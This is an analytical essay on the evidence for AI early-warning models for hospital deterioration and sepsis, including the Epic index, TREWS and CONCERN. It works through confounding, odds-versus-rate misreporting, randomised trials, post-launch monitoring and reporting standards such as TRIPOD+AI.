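Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

Several press reports gave that last figure as 18% fewer deaths. The headline of Europa Press' *Una IA reduce un 18% la mortalidad de los pacientes hospitalizados* (2026) applies it to the mortality of hospital patients in general, although the article correctly describes adjusted odds among high-risk patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* makes the same mistake in its title. Odds are deaths divided by survivors, so a death rate of 23.1% means odds of 0.300. Cutting those odds by 18% gives 0.246, or a death rate of about 19.8%. The adjusted result is therefore closer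 to 14% fewer deaths. The unadjusted death rate fell by 19%, which is close to the headlines' 18% only by coincidence.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. The *NEJM AI* study evaluated a package that included staff training, alerts in the record and automatic calls, and the researchers say the benefit probably came from the combination. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm". *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) appropriately describes the finding as an association.

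The extra calls were probably only part of the explanation. For every 100 high-risk patients, about 12 more had a rapid response call and, using the adjusted figure, about 3 fewer died. If the extra calls alone had caused the fall in deaths, more than one in four of them would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. The training could account for some of the fall, as could earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway.

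The high-risk group may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 patients reached the highest category before the launch and 231 died. If trained nurses then took readings more often, they might detect brief abnormalities that put another 240 patients with milder illness in that category, 12 of whom die. The category's death rate would fall from 23.1% to 19.6% even if no lives were saved. Adjusting for risk would remove some of this effect, but only as far as the recorded data distinguish the milder patients from the others.

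### A weaker score with a stronger response

The New Jersey study compared the index and its automatic calls with the hospitals' earlier care. At Yale, Edelson and colleagues compared scores with each other and found that the same index ranked patients less accurately than NEWS at all seven hospitals. Because the studies made different comparisons, their results do not necessarily conflict.

At the stricter threshold at Yale, NEWS caught about 67 of every 100 deteriorations and the Epic index about 54. Suppose that staff review only 30% of the patients whom NEWS flags, because a nurse has to notice the score and phone someone, but 90% of those whom the index flags, because the software alerts staff automatically. Staff would then review 20 of every 100 deteriorating patients with NEWS and 49 with the index. If NEWS alerts were also automatic and staff reviewed 90% of the patients flagged,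 they would review 60. A hospital could therefore benefit from installing the index, but more from automating NEWS.

To settle whether automatic calls should come from the Epic index or from NEWS, a study would need to randomly assign wards to one or the other, with thresholds that produce the same number of calls. The New Jersey study did not make this comparison, so its result gives no reason to prefer the index to NEWS.

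An earlier study of the index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), had a better comparison group. It covered 9,938 patients on four general medicine units at one academic hospital, where an index score above a threshold sent an alert that prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only patients above the threshold trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the intervention. The risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the intervention.

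This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison, though it applies mainly to patients near the threshold. The outcome is harder to interpret because Gallo and colleagues counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey programme used more calls to help patients. The New Jersey programme could therefore have looked harmful by Gallo's measure even if it worked as intended. Deaths are a safer outcome for comparing such programmes because they depend less directly on staff decisions than calls do.

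### TREWS and prompt responses

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a machine-learning sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. Its main outcome study, from 2022, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

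All the patients in that analysis had an alert, so the comparison shows the association with a prompt response, not the effect of having TREWS. The prompt responses were also not randomized. To confirm an alert, a clinician had to agree that the patient had sepsis, which is easier when the signs are obvious.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 flagged patients have obvious sepsis and 12% of them die, while the other 400 have unusual symptoms and 20% of them die. Suppose also that clinicians confirm 80% of the obvious cases within three hours but only 40% of the unusual ones, and that response time doesn't affect whether any patient dies.

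| | Obvious cases | Unusual cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 480 | 160 | 89.6 | 14.0% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 120 | 240 | 62.4 | 17.3% |

In this example, mortality is 3.3 points lower after a prompt response, the same as the reported difference, although responding promptly saved nobody. The real study adjusted for differences between patients, which would correct the bias here if the record showed whose symptoms were unusual, but could not correct for what only the clinician at the bedside noticed. Bias can also make prompt responses seem less useful than they are, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

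Later work on TREWS has not resolved the problem, and no randomised trial of it seems to have appeared. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used the system at a 285-bed hospital. The hospital had previously used a rule-based sepsis alert, so even a perfect comparison with its earlier care would measure TREWS against that alert rather than against no alert. An October 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, attributes much of the system's success to nurses and intensive care doctors helping to design it. This is plausible, but the commentary relies on the same outcome study, which did not test the design process.

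Moving such a model to another hospital is also difficult. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) describe trying to implement TREWScore, a score for septic shock in intensive care. They had problems with differences in the patients, the available inputs and the definition of the outcome.

A 2026 trial of a cardiac arrest model had the same weakness as the TREWS comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covered 35,627 ward admissions, of which 2,906 triggered an alert. Of the patients with alerts, the researchers classed the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours as the "guided" group and the rest as the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the guided group (about 15 patients) and 2.07%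 of the usual care group (about 31).

Grouping patients by what happened after the alert also biases the comparison. A patient whose heart stops 20 minutes after an alert, before anyone can respond, would fall into the usual care group unless the researchers handled such cases separately. If 8 of the 31 arrests in that group happened this way, moving them to the guided group would leave 23 arrests in each.

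### Randomised trials

Random assignment avoids these problems because it determines who gets the alerts before anyone knows how the patients will do. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) covered 10,422 visits to an 85-bed heart ward, randomised in clusters. For some beds, staff could see a display of how the patient's predicted risk was changing, based partly on continuous heart and breathing monitors. Staff received training but did not have to respond in any particular way.

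The display made no difference to the main outcome, which covered deaths, emergency transfers to intensive care, emergency intubations, cardiac arrests and emergency surgery. The model's predictions were still related to how long patients stayed in hospital. Those with a large spike in predicted risk stayed for an average of 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 days for the others.

The trial is weaker evidence against such displays than it first appears. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and those patients then left the analysis. Keim‐Malpass and colleagues report that sicker patients tended to be moved to beds with displays. Removing sick patients from the group without displays would make that group look healthier, which could hide a benefit of the displays. The moves also suggest that clinicians valued the displays, although that doesn't mean the displays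 helped patients.

The trial of CONCERN, a model that uses patterns in nurses' documentation, had a very different result. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the model and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients in units with the model had an over 35% lower risk of death and were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care. An evaluation that counted those transfers as deterioration would have scored some of the extra care as harm.

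This trial is the best evidence here that a learned model can save lives, because it compared randomly assigned units and measured deaths. The effective sample is smaller than 60,000, since patients in the same unit share staff and routines. The trial tested the model together with the staff's response to it.

Columbia says that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. CONCERN relies on signs of nurses' worry, so it could not have detected the deterioration independently of them.

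*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for another randomised trial, in South Korea. It uses a stepped-wedge design, in which clusters such as wards or hospitals all start without the model and switch to it at randomly chosen times. Comparing clusters that have switched with those still waiting helps to separate the model's effect from changes that affect all clusters over time. The team includes staff of VUNO, a medical AI company.

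### Why a benefit doesn't prove sound reasoning

CONCERN lowered mortality, even though it would be a poor model for finding patients whom no nurse is worried about. A model can help by spreading information that staff already have, or by sending someone to the bedside. Suppose 5% of patients on a ward have a problem that nobody has noticed, and a program picks 100 patients at random for an extra review. The program uses no physiological data, but the reviewers will see about five patients with an unnoticed problem and may save some of them, so a trial comparing the program with usual care could find a benefit. To show that a model's choice of patients produced the benefit, a trial would have to compare it with the same number of reviews of patients chosen another way, such as by NEWS2.

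A model that responds correctly to every vital sign can still fail to help patients if staff don't respond to its alerts. According to the 2026 commentary, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. The null result on the heart ward could reflect an inaccurate model, a display that added little to what staff already knew, or staff who saw the risk but had no agreed response.

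A benefit at one hospital may also depend on habits that later change. Suppose a hospital that uses CONCERN installs monitors that automatically record every patient's vital signs each hour. Extra readings would no longer show that a nurse was worried, so the model would lose part of its signal. The original trial would still be sound, but it would describe a practice the hospital no longer followed. Response curves and recognition tests remain useful after a successful trial because they help predict which changes would make the model fail.

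### Monitoring after launch

Hospitals can't rely on accuracy alone to monitor a live model, because accuracy can fall when staff act on the alerts. Refitting the model on records from the live period can make the model worse, because patients whom staff saved by acting on alerts will look low-risk in those records.

Some checks don't depend on outcomes. The hospital can rerun the constructed patients after every software update, and any change in the response curves must come from the software. It can also track how often each input is missing, how often staff order the tests that the model uses, how many alerts each ward receives and how quickly staff respond. A sudden change in test ordering is a reason to repeat the recognition test, even if the number of alerts is steady.

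To measure a model's accuracy without the effect of the treatment its alerts prompt, a hospital would have to withhold some alerts at random. That is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives, though it may be acceptable for a new alert of unknown value while NEWS2 remains in use. Introducing a new version ward by ward, in random order, provides a comparison group without permanently withholding the new version from any ward.

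### What reporting standards ask for

Two checklists set out what researchers should report about such models. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model, whether with regression or machine learning. Its items include the patients, the inputs, the outcome, the handling of missing data and the model's performance. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the early use of AI decision support with real patients. Its items include how staff used the system, whether they followed its advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the system during the study.

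Neither checklist requires a test against a clinical score. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should refer to existing models when explaining the reasons for a study, but they can do that by citing NEWS2 without calculating any patient's score. Both checklists are reporting standards, so a study can follow them fully and still have a weak comparison group. A hospital that wants response curves, a recognition test or a count of disagreements with NEWS2 will have to ask the developer for them or produce them itself.
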